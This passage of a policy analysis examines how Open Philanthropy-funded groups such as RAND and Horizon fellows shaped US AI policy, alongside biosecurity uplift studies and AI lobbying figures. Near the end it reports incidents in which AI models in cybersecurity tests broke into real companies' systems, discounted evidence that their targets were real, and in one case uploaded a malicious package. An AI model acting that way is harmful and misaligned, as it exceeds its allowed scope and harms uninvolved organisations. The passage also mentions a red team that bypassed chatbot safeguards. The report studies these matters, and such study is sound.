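A better example would have been the order's concern with models that copy themselves or deceive people to escape human control. Researchers who worry about catastrophic risk had long discussed these dangers, and few other people in Washington had. The wording suggests that their ideas had reached the White House, but it does not show that RAND brought them there. Alstott did not mention either danger in his testimony.

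The best evidence of RAND's involvement is therefore Hiday's acknowledgement. The order's resemblance to the testimony makes it more likely that RAND's help concerned large models and synthetic DNA, but cannot establish who wrote any given sentence.

### The rest of the order

Pirate Wires, a technology news site, reported that this was the longest executive order ever written, citing the Brookings Institution. It fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. Section 4 takes up about eight and a half pages, and the parts that correspond to Alstott's recommendations take up roughly four. The reporting requirements for models and clusters fit on one page.

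Even Section 4 covered much that Alstott had not raised in his testimony. It called for guidance on labelling AI-generated images and text, a public consultation on models whose weights anyone can download, and a plan for how the military and intelligence agencies would use AI.

The rest dealt with very different subjects. The order directed the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security to speed up visas for AI specialists, and the Energy Department to set up a programme to train 500 new researchers by 2025. The Labor Department was to write advice for employers on protecting workers' jobs, pay and privacy. The Attorney General had 90 days to convene the heads of the government's civil rights offices to discuss discrimination by automated systems. The order also called for agencies to promote competition in AI and stop dominant firms from putting rivals at a disadvantage, which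 AI companies would probably have left out if they had controlled the drafting.

Critics of Open Philanthropy's network also influenced the order. One of them, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had co-written the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the order lists among the "important steps" it would build on. If the 10²⁶ threshold is a sign of RAND's influence, the reference to the Blueprint is a sign of his.

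Page counts understate the importance of Section 4. Its reporting requirements put a legal duty on private companies, while the provisions on immigration, workers and civil rights mostly required federal agencies to hold meetings, write reports and publish guidance. That one page of requirements probably mattered more to an AI developer in 2023 than the sections on visas and jobs.

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, led the creation of the order, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a November 2023 profile in Politico Magazine. The profile describes Reed as one of the Democratic Party's most important policy thinkers for decades. It traces the White House's approach to his and Biden's belief that the big technology companies had become arrogant and that Washington had protected them from the consequences of their actions. Given those views, Reed did not need effective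 altruists to persuade him that AI companies should be accountable to the government, though he may have needed someone to explain technical details such as computing thresholds.

Ben Buchanan, whom CSET had lent to the White House, also worked on its AI policy. Documents obtained by the Washington Examiner show that Matheny, then a White House official, had recruited him. Some of Matheny's influence on the administration may therefore have come through people he hired before he left for RAND, and it would not show up in any draft that RAND sent.

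### RAND's later account

In 2025 a RAND spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that RAND's researchers had provided "technical expertise and analysis to inform the EO in response to requests from policymakers".

This is consistent with what RAND had said in 2023. Alstott and his colleagues could have sent drafts to the White House without Matheny writing any of them, and Matheny could truthfully have told his staff that their analyses had informed the order. But "no role" on its own understates his involvement, since he ran the organisation and knew about the work before Biden signed the order. It is unclear whether the research fund he had set up with Open Philanthropy's money paid for any of that work.

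RAND answered the charge that it had pushed its own priorities by saying it acted "in response to requests." Even if officials asked for help, RAND's influence would depend on how open their requests were. An official who asks "what should we do about AI and biological weapons?" gives a think tank much more influence than one who asks it to check a number. RAND did not tell Fox News what the requests were.

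The spokesperson also said that existential threat was "not the lens" through which RAND approached AI. That is believable of RAND as a whole, which studies many subjects, but less so of Alstott, whose testimony was mostly about preventing catastrophes.

### Is it unusual for a think tank to help with drafting?

Outside experts often help governments write policy, and RAND does so routinely. It manages four government-funded research centres that work on national and homeland security. Bordelon himself told Schreckinger that it was not "necessarily uncommon" for people like Matheny and Alstott to go from the White House to a think tank and keep working closely with their former colleagues. He was more concerned about their links to an ideological movement associated with the leading AI companies, and about the money behind it.

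Other groups with wealthy backers have done at least as much to shape policy. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, reported that a group of technology investors and executives helped draft and promote the 2024 law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The group later received money from the billionaire Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, and its leader, Jacob Helberg, then started preparing an executive order. But Helberg's group was an openly political campaign, while RAND describes itself as nonpartisan and asks people to trust its research for that reason.

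RAND's usual safeguards may not have covered this work well. According to a note in Alstott's testimony, RAND protects its independence by checking the quality of its research, publishing it openly and disclosing who paid for it. These rules suit published reports, because readers can look up the funder and challenge the evidence. But drafts for the White House are private, so an outsider could not check the reasoning behind them or find out whether a donor with strong views on AI had paid for the researchers' time.

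The source of the money also matters. When the Pentagon hires RAND, the government chooses the question and can judge the answer against its own needs. A foundation that pays for research on emerging technology helps decide which experts have answers ready when an official calls. Officials who did not know about the grants could have mistaken one donor's priorities for the whole field's, although Reed's staff also had advice from companies, universities and civil rights groups for comparison.

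### Revocation

Two RAND researchers warned in April 2024 that the order "could be overturned by a new president" and suggested that Congress consider more permanent laws. Cruz quoted the warning in his letter as evidence that RAND was still working to support Biden's policy. The order had lasted less than fifteen months when Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. In a follow-up order, Trump soon told his advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under it (Federal Register, 2025).

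His administration later returned to one of the ideas on Alstott's list. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test some of their models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that the centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations. In June Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, according to Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026).

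A government assessment before release is closer to Alstott's third recommendation than anything in Section 4 of Biden's order, which relied on companies to report test results. But Trump's order asked for cooperation, while Alstott had wanted a requirement. The White House announced another order and an accord with AI companies in September. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them at the announcement.

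## Was the research on catastrophic AI risk too weak to guide policy?

In 2023 the research on catastrophic AI risk could not establish how likely a catastrophe was. It gave policymakers good reason to have AI models tested, which was much of what Biden asked of companies in his executive order, but it could not settle how tightly to restrict the models. Six leaders of the House Science Committee had a narrower concern. They wrote to the director of NIST, the federal standards agency, on 14 December 2023 because they thought the agency was about to spend public money on research that fell short of normal scientific standards.

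### The letter to NIST

The White House had just told NIST to set up an AI Safety Institute, which would write technical guidance on AI risks and pay outside researchers to study them. The signers were the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and the leaders of two subcommittees, including Rep. Valerie Foushee and Jay Obernolte, according to a press release from Foushee's office, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). Obernolte later co-wrote the draft Great American AI Act.

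One complaint was about how NIST planned to award the money. According to Lucas's spokesperson, Heather Vaughan, NIST staff told committee staff on 2 November, three days after Biden signed the order, that the agency intended to fund two outside groups without any apparent competition or public notice (Politico, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, 2023). She said lawmakers grew more concerned when NIST did not mention the plan at a public listening session on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

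The members also criticised the field itself. They wrote that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from revising work after expert criticism. They said researchers disagreed about the field's scope and basic definitions, and that outside groups often "hide behind secrecy". Nextgov reported in *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* that the members also wanted NIST to avoid funding evaluation methods that lacked validity. They thought good tests of whether AI systems could be trusted might take years to develop.

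NIST could have fixed the first problem by holding a public competition, but the money could still have gone to weak research, especially if most applicants came from a field with low standards.

The members did not name either group NIST planned to fund, but in a footnote they cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of research that had not gone through academic peer review. Three of their other sources were papers co-written by Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher who had criticised the focus on extinction in Politico's October story. Raji is an expert on auditing AI systems, so it was sensible to cite her on how to test them. But she was also on one side of the dispute, and a committee that objected to researchers citing one another could have drawn on a wider range of critics.

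### The planned grant to RAND

Politico reported on 19 December that RAND was one of the two intended recipients. Its sources were an unnamed AI researcher and an unnamed AI policy professional at a major technology company. Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny the report, NIST would not say, and RAND did not answer questions about a partnership. The footnote is consistent with the report but is weak evidence for it, because the committee could have picked RAND's study simply because it was well known.

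The two sources also told Politico that committee members and staff were worried about RAND's funding from Open Philanthropy and RAND's growing interest in existential risk. The members did not mention this funding in the passages that their offices and the press published. The objections in those passages would apply equally to a badly reviewed study with a different donor.

NIST told Politico that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and that "no determinations have been made". Those statements are hard to reconcile with Vaughan's account of the November briefing, unless NIST had since changed its mind. If it had, the committee's questions may well have been the reason.

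It is unclear whether NIST ever made either grant. In February 2025 the staff of NIST's AI Safety Institute were expecting to lose their jobs, according to Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025). Three months later the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of another House committee, the Select Committee on the CCP, asked the Commerce Department to give the institute a larger role in assessing China's progress in AI, the committee announced in *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute's Role* (2025). The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By January 2026 the centre's expected work included security analyses of the leading AI models, Government Executive (2026) reported.

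RAND spokesperson Erin Dick objected to the footnote. She said that the committee had misrepresented the report, and that the report had gone through the same quality checks as every RAND report, including peer review. Politico updated its article to include her reply.

Dick and the committee meant different things by "peer review". RAND arranges its own reviews, and the final version of the biology study thanks four expert reviewers by name. One helped run a RAND research centre, two were adjunct researchers at RAND, and the fourth had been the Pentagon's director of operational testing. They were qualified, but an academic journal would normally look for reviewers outside the authors' organisation, and its editor could refuse to publish the paper.

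### RAND's study of biological attacks

The report the committee cited, Mouton, Lucas and Guest's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2023), contained only preliminary findings. They found that AI chatbots could produce worrying text about biological weapons, but left it to later research to establish whether the text would help anyone carry out an attack. Without that answer, the finding was of little use to policymakers, because a terrorist might have found the same information with a search engine.

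Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) published their answer in January in a final report with the same main title. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team could use only the internet, while two others could also use a chatbot. The teams were assigned at random and had seven weeks to write a plan, with a limit of 80 hours' work per person.

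Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The final score combined biological and practical feasibility, with a penalty for plans that were strong on one but very weak on the other. The researchers used three extra teams to examine the effect of experience.

| Team | Number of plans | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 |
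| Internet and chatbot A | 4 | 3.64 |
| Internet and chatbot B | 4 | 2.96 |
| Extra teams with little knowledge of biology or chatbots, plus a chatbot | 2 | 1.69 |
| Extra team skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards, plus chatbot B | 1 | 5.24 |

In the main comparison, the teams with chatbots scored an average of 0.22 points lower than the teams without them. This gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). None of the fifteen plans reached the range the researchers called satisfactory.

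The team that was skilled at getting around safeguards had the highest score. After reading its chat logs and talking to its members, Mouton and colleagues attributed the score to careful reading of academic papers. Only four experts scored that plan, and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A typical reduction would have moved the team to second place.

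The study was too small to rule out useful help from a chatbot. The 95 percent confidence interval calculated from RAND's figures runs from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to about 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that differences between the people on each team probably mattered more than the chatbots did, and recommended using more teams in future studies.

The study also covered only planning. For that reason, Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought RAND may have overstated its result when it announced that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state group. His criticism is fair, although RAND erred toward reassurance, the opposite of what its critics had accused it of.

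RAND's reviewers missed at least one mistake. The report notes that only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years involved a biological weapon, and gives this as 0.0001 percent. The correct figure is about 0.017 percent. The error does not affect the experiment, but outside critics are good at catching mistakes like this.

The study fits poorly with the theory that Open Philanthropy was paying RAND for frightening results. Jeff Alstott, who had told senators that advances in AI would eventually let one person cause a pandemic, oversaw the research programme that produced it. Yet RAND published a finding that did not support his warning, at least for the chatbots of 2023. The researchers even noted that one of their observations resembled Raji's comment that "this is stuff that you can literally Google".

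One effective altruist had passed on earlier claims about chatbots and biological weapons in the movement's newsletter. The same person also publicised the result in an EA Forum post, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, and thought it important "to boost this negative result". This is only one person, but people should do the same when evidence goes against something they have told others.

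RAND was less open about the funding. The report attributes it to "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations", so a reader cannot tell whether Open Philanthropy paid for the study. RAND had been answering questions about that donor for months and could easily have added a sentence to clarify this.

Researchers at RAND continued to worry about biology. Some of them co-wrote *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024), published in Nature later that year. A test of 2023 chatbots cannot show what later ones will do, so their continued concern does not contradict the test's results. But a fear that always concerns the next model is difficult to disprove, and critics can reasonably ask what result would make the researchers less worried.

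### Does the field mostly cite itself?

The committee's word "self-referential" could mean that AI safety researchers cite one another too much, or that they rarely hear from anyone who disagrees. The evidence is better for the second reading.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors studied AI safety as a community with its own ways of producing knowledge. They argued that effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk had brought several overlapping groups together, and that web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions kept the community going. They imagined a student who joins a reading group on superintelligence, takes a job at an AI company because of it, and spends her evenings reading safety research on the community's forums. At each stage she meets people who already share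 the same concerns.

This explains how a group could become too sure of itself, but it can't show that the group's conclusions are wrong. Many academic fields also recruit students through enthusiastic teachers and then train them to think alike. Ahmed and her co-authors stressed that AI safety differed because its moral convictions and factual claims were closely tied, while its members were gaining influence over policy.

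Funding also links members of the community. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reported that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 for work on advanced AI. Researchers and their funders often share offices, friends and homes. Transformer disclosed that Coefficient Giving was also its own main funder, so its criticism came from inside the network.

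David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, had asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. A common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." The House members were complaining about something similar.

Another answer was that peer review takes too long. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is "like three years in the rest of the world". Researchers in most of machine learning also post papers online before review, and one of the main conferences condemned reviewers for handing the job to ChatGPT. The committee was therefore holding AI safety to a standard that much of AI research also failed to meet, though a government agency can still insist on that standard for work it funds.

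Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), measured the separation between researchers who work on AI safety and those who work on AI ethics, which covers most of what critics call present harms. They examined 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 73.5 percent of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' collaborations were with other ethics researchers. By this measure, the ethics community, to which Raji belongs, was almost as closed as the safety community she criticised.

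Roytburg and Miller's data also count against the idea that safety research avoids review altogether, since 2,874 of the papers were purely about safety and had appeared at conferences, most of which review submissions. But they deliberately left out preprints, and their sample didn't include forum posts. The work that worried the committee often appears in those places, so the real separation may be wider. They also measured co-authorship, not citations, so the narrow version of the committee's charge remains untested.

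Independent checking seems to be rare even in published work. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Nine discussed their own limitations seriously, but none cited an outside team's replication, audit or test of its main claim. The sample is very small, and Navaie judged all the papers himself while proposing a new code of conduct for the field. He also did not score a comparison group of ordinary AI papers, which might have done no better.

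The field had at least become less isolated at the top. The senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a large review of the evidence, included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who both take the risk of extinction seriously. They also included Arvind Narayanan, a well-known sceptic of predictions of extinction, and Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office's work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Advisers do not necessarily agree with everything in a report, but these included critics whom a closed community would not have invited.

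### Was it science fiction?

In 2023, Suresh Venkatasubramanian called the concern with existential risk speculative science fiction. That concern includes several fears, and the evidence since then has been stronger for some than for others.

The best public experiment on biology gives his side some support. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks, they attempted laboratory tasks modelled on producing a virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading chatbots with the safety filters switched off, while the others had only the internet. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the people who judged the results did not know who had used a chatbot.

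Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Over time, people with chatbots became less convinced that the chatbots were helping, while people without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

The chatbots may still have helped a little. The group with chatbots did better on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a chatbot made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large effect in mid-2025 unlikely, but not a moderate one. Only nine people finished the core tasks, too few to conclude much more.

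AI companies have been more cautious about newer models. Anthropic has one risk threshold for models that could help someone make known chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one for novel weapons. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

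These decisions are weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because a company may treat a model as dangerous only because it cannot show that the model is safe. But they make it hard to call the danger science fiction, since Anthropic has commercial reasons not to restrict its own products. A trial of the late-2026 models with enough participants would be more informative than either.

The fear of AI systems escaping human control sounded even more far-fetched in 2023, but there are now some real, if limited, examples. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence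 that their targets were real and carried on. One of them uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

Human error played a large part in Anthropic's four cases, and the company found no attempt by the models to hide what they were doing. A sceptic could fairly call the cases accidents with badly secured software. But the AI systems also ignored signs that they should stop and caused harm that nobody had asked for, which safety researchers had been warning about for years. The cases don't help to estimate the probability of human extinction, for which the evidence is still mostly argument.

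## What can be shown about the network's influence on policy?

Open Philanthropy's grantees had good access to the people writing AI policy, and RAND helped draft part of one executive order. There is much less evidence that the grantees changed what officials decided. Officials later rejected or reversed several of the policies they supported, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they controlled AI policy.

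The reports and the arguments that followed them often ran four different claims together:

| Claim | What it means | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Someone from the network works for an official or regularly advises one | Staff lists, payroll documents or meeting records |
| Agreement | The official and the network want the same policy | Public statements, with dates that show who held the view first |
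| Drafting | Someone from the network wrote words or chose numbers that went into a policy | Drafts, emails or an admission by either side |
| Control | The network can get policies that officials would otherwise reject, and can block policies it dislikes | Repeated decisions in the network's favour, against officials' known views or strong opposition |

Access is the easiest of these to prove, and people often treat it as proof of the rest. Suppose a senator has wanted tighter limits on chip sales to China for years, takes on a fellow who also wants them, and then introduces a bill. The fellow had access and the two agreed, but the senator might have introduced the same bill without the fellow. Drafting is better evidence of influence, though a person can draft a policy that somebody else has chosen.

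This test will miss some influence. People in a congressional office give most of their advice in conversation or private emails, so a fellow could change a senator's mind without leaving anything for a reporter to find. The network's failure to get a policy it wanted is therefore stronger evidence of limited influence than a lack of documents is.

Politico's October 2023 story established that the network had access to policymakers, and that December RAND acknowledged that it had helped draft policy. Most of the evidence since then concerns export controls, the rules on what companies may sell abroad.

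### Fellows who worked on export controls

The Washington Examiner reported that many effective altruists support limits on selling the most advanced chips to China because China is interested in military AI and has weak safeguards on research. Two fellows profiled on Horizon's website had worked on such limits, the newspaper found. One did work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other, a data scientist, went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces the controls, and studied whether they could reduce "converged AI and bio risks". Both received offers to stay in government.

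The data scientist's subject is close to Open Philanthropy's concerns, and the bureau might not have studied it without him. But an agency must take several more steps to turn research into a rule, and the newspaper did not link either fellow to a particular provision.

Michael McCaul, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, was a prominent critic of China long before Horizon placed anyone. In the committee's *BIS Report* (2024), he argued that China had been getting around US export controls for more than 20 years and deceiving the officials in charge of them. A fellow in that office who supported export controls was helping him do what he already wanted.

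Export controls are also an ordinary subject for technical staff. *Where They're Serving*, a list of 2026 placements from a different fellowship programme, TechCongress, includes them among the topics that fellows will advise on.

The network's influence is harder to judge in the case of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. While his office hosted a Horizon fellow, it wrote letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office about Nvidia's relationship with China. In August 2025, after hosting the fellow, Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have made US chipmakers offer their best chips to American customers before foreign ones. His office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill.

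A technology specialist in a small Senate office may well have worked on the bill, which would count as drafting. The office's silence is not evidence of this, though, since congressional offices often ignore questions about their staff. Banks also had strong views of his own, and described the AI race as part of a "second cold war" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). He later introduced another chip bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, whose support was too broad for one fellow to explain. Three Democrats and two other Republicans introduced it with him (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026), and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved a bill of the same name in January 2026 (House Select Committee on China, *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology*, 2026).

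Companies also lobbied on the GAIN AI Act. Anthropic listed it among its lobbying subjects for the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Lobbying disclosures don't include positions, but Anthropic publicly supports export controls, so it probably supported the bill. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Nvidia and AMD, which sell the chips, lobbied on changes to the export rules in early 2026.

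The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of its annual defence bill. White House officials then urged Congress to reject it, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025), and Congress left it out of the final law. Banks said in March 2026 that the Commerce Department had put much of the act into its rules for Nvidia's H200 chip, but that Congress still needed to make it law. Those rules let Nvidia sell the chip to Chinese customers under certain conditions. Supporters of strict controls therefore got some of their conditions attached to sales that many of them had wanted to prevent.

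### Where the fellows went afterwards

Horizon made nine placements with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, which suggests that it was not working for either party. This split is weaker evidence about the network's influence, because both parties have members who want chip controls and members who worry about catastrophic risk.

In a call for applicants reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), Horizon says that host organisations fully supervise and direct its fellows' work. If offices follow this arrangement, Horizon cannot give fellows assignments. Fellows can still suggest ideas that their supervisors adopt, and Congress takes on fellows partly for their ideas.

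A fellow who takes a permanent job could have more influence on policy than one who leaves after a year. Horizon told applicants in 2026 that over 90 percent of its former fellows had moved into full-time roles "in policy and government". Founders Pledge had earlier put the share who stayed in policy or public service at 100 percent, but thought it was too early to judge the fellowship's effect on careers. Both figures include think tank jobs, so neither measures how many fellows stayed in government. Horizon had placed more than 80 people since 2022 and was placing another 35 in 2026, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*.

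Some of those people would have found government jobs anyway. *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?*, from Harvard's People Lab, compares fellows with finalists who did not get a place, using data on more than 2,000 applicants to four US fellowship programmes. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than those finalists to hold a government job. They were still more likely to work in government up to eight years after they started.

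If Horizon's fellowship works similarly, Open Philanthropy's early money has changed who works in Washington. This change is a form of access and probably the fellowship's most lasting effect.

### Whose money paid Ben Buchanan?

Ben Buchanan had much better access than any Horizon fellow in Congress, because he worked on AI policy in the White House. Jason Matheny, who held several senior posts there between March 2021 and June 2022, brought him in from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The Washington Examiner published the details in April 2026, using documents it obtained through a freedom of information request.

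Buchanan had been directing CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. Georgetown University paid his salary and benefits while he worked at the White House, and the government repaid Georgetown every month, so taxpayers funded that work. Even if Georgetown first paid him from CSET's grants, the government's money would have replaced the grant money.

Moskovitz and Tuna provided most of the funding for the think tank where Buchanan had worked under Matheny. Without that job he might never have been a candidate for his White House position, but they did not pay for him to work in the White House.

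Buchanan replied that he had followed the rules, answered only to the White House, and spent his whole career trying to ensure that the United States led the world in AI and that the technology was safe. He added that Trump had also used the Act to hire AI experts, and that Congress had passed it to bring in "technical academics". That description fits the Act's present use better than its original purpose.

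His answer deals well with who gave him orders, but less well with where his ideas came from, since an official can be completely loyal to the president and still bring what he learned at a think tank to the job.

Semafor called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of Biden's restrictions on chip exports, so he did influence policy. The main restrictions, which the Commerce Department issued in October 2022, cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The department tightened them in October 2023, the same month Matheny told RAND's staff that their analyses had informed new export controls.

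It is harder to show that Open Philanthropy influenced policy through Buchanan. Senior officials in Biden's White House wanted to slow China's military progress and had the authority to reject his advice. The 2022 restrictions were probably not meant to help Anthropic, because the company had not yet released a product at the time.

The Washington Examiner wrote that Trump's administration "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports", without naming the rule. This was the AI diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, a week before Biden left office. It would have limited sales of advanced chips to most countries. The department announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule. The older restrictions on China stayed in place, although the H200 decision later loosened them.

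The policy most closely associated with Buchanan outlasted the president he worked for, probably because many Republicans also wanted it. The broader rule had less support and lasted four months.

### The companies' campaign in 2024

In May 2024, seven months after his first story about Open Philanthropy, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that a rival group of lobbyists was gaining the upper hand. IBM and Meta led a loosely coordinated campaign that included Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, smaller AI companies and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that AI was less an existential danger than a business opportunity, and that strict rules would give America's lead to China. Axios (2024) reported that month that Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator were visiting lawmakers' offices more often.

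Several influential lawmakers had become less interested in strict rules. Representative Ted Lieu had said in 2023 that he was "freaked out" by the most advanced AI systems. A year later, as co-chair of the House AI Task Force, he told Bordelon that he would need to know the specific threat before he could legislate. Jay Obernolte, the task force's chairman, called licensing "the wrong path" and thought his colleagues had become more realistic about the dangers.

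Senator Todd Young said that as people learned more about AI models, they grew more comfortable with what the government had already done. Young had hosted a Horizon fellow, so his answer is some evidence against the idea that hosting one turns a senator into a supporter of strict AI rules. The evidence is limited because the fellow worked mainly on biotechnology, not AI.

Bordelon's evidence about the companies, like his evidence about the fellows, showed access but not influence. He reported that Obernolte had spent months talking to IBM and its allies, but Obernolte has a graduate degree in AI and may have been sceptical before those talks. Lieu's demand for a specific threat was a reasonable response to the state of the research in 2024, whoever had been lobbying him.

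We therefore can't conclude from the article that the companies controlled Congress. It is better evidence that effective altruists didn't control it, since the leaders of the House's work on AI were moving away from them within months, which would be hard to explain if they had.

*The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, an Associated Press article published by ABC News the same year, gives some idea of how the companies lobbied. Their lobbyists spent much of their time explaining the technology with slides and briefing papers. Craig Albright, the top lobbyist for a software trade group, said they were "pushing on an open door". Representative Don Beyer said they constantly argued that Congress should not copy the European Union's AI law.

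Lawmakers and lobbyists credited this campaign with the lack of AI legislation. Lobbyists have an obvious reason to say so, and Congress often fails to legislate anyway. But Varun Krovi, who lobbied for the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, used the same approach and called it "incredibly powerful". Horizon's fellows, the safety groups and the companies all offered Congress expertise it lacked, and the companies had far more people to provide that expertise.

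By the end of 2025, the White House's desire for the leading AI companies to succeed had largely displaced discussion of how to regulate them, according to Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026).

### Comparing the money

The latest lobbying disclosures cover July to September 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million, more than any other large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*).

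The figures for the previous quarter come from Stan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. They appear to be based on a narrower count than POGO's, so the jump between the two quarters is misleading. Anthropic's figure for 2023 comes from the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

| Company | Period | Federal lobbying | Source |
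|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023 | $210,000 | Washington Examiner |
| Anthropic and OpenAI together | 2025 | $6 million | Transformer |
| Google | 2025 | $16.5 million | Transformer |
| Meta | 2025 | $26 million | Transformer |
| OpenAI | April–June 2026 | $1.2 million | Stan |
| Nvidia | April–June 2026 | $1.25 million | Stan |
| Anthropic | April–June 2026 | $1.97 million | Stan |
| Meta | April–June 2026 | $5.99 million | Stan |
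| Meta | July–September 2026 | $5.9 million | Gold |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | July–September 2026 | about $7.5 million | POGO |

These totals cover everything the companies lobbied on, including children's online safety, copyright and taxes.

Open Philanthropy's grants were much larger than AI companies' lobbying spending. It gave RAND $30 million in 2023, more than 140 times what Anthropic spent on lobbying that year. Coefficient Giving has granted more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $37 million on lobbying over roughly the same period, by POGO's count.

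Research grants and lobbying payments are not directly comparable. Much of the grant money was spent outside Washington, and private foundations generally may not pay for lobbying. The companies' lobbying totals also leave out their own research, advertising and gifts to think tanks. The comparison does support one part of the 2023 stories, because Open Philanthropy was a very large funder of AI expertise in Washington when the new AI companies had barely started lobbying.

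Counting lobbyists gives a fairer comparison of direct pressure on the government. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for Public Citizen, found that 3,570 people lobbied on AI in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Many worked for more than one client. If each person is counted once per client, companies and their trade groups hired 5,016 lobbyists and everyone else hired 1,094. The second figure includes universities and unions as well as AI safety groups.

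Public Citizen, which campaigns for AI regulation, counted any lobbyist who mentioned AI in a filing, including those who work for hospitals and shops, so the 5,016 were certainly not all fighting safety rules. But even Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, IBM and Nvidia, all members of the campaign that Bordelon described in 2024, together had 166 AI lobbyists in 2025, while Horizon took about four years to place 80 fellows, many of them in think tanks. One fellow may well have more effect than one lobbyist, because a fellow works in one office full-time and a lobbyist only visits.

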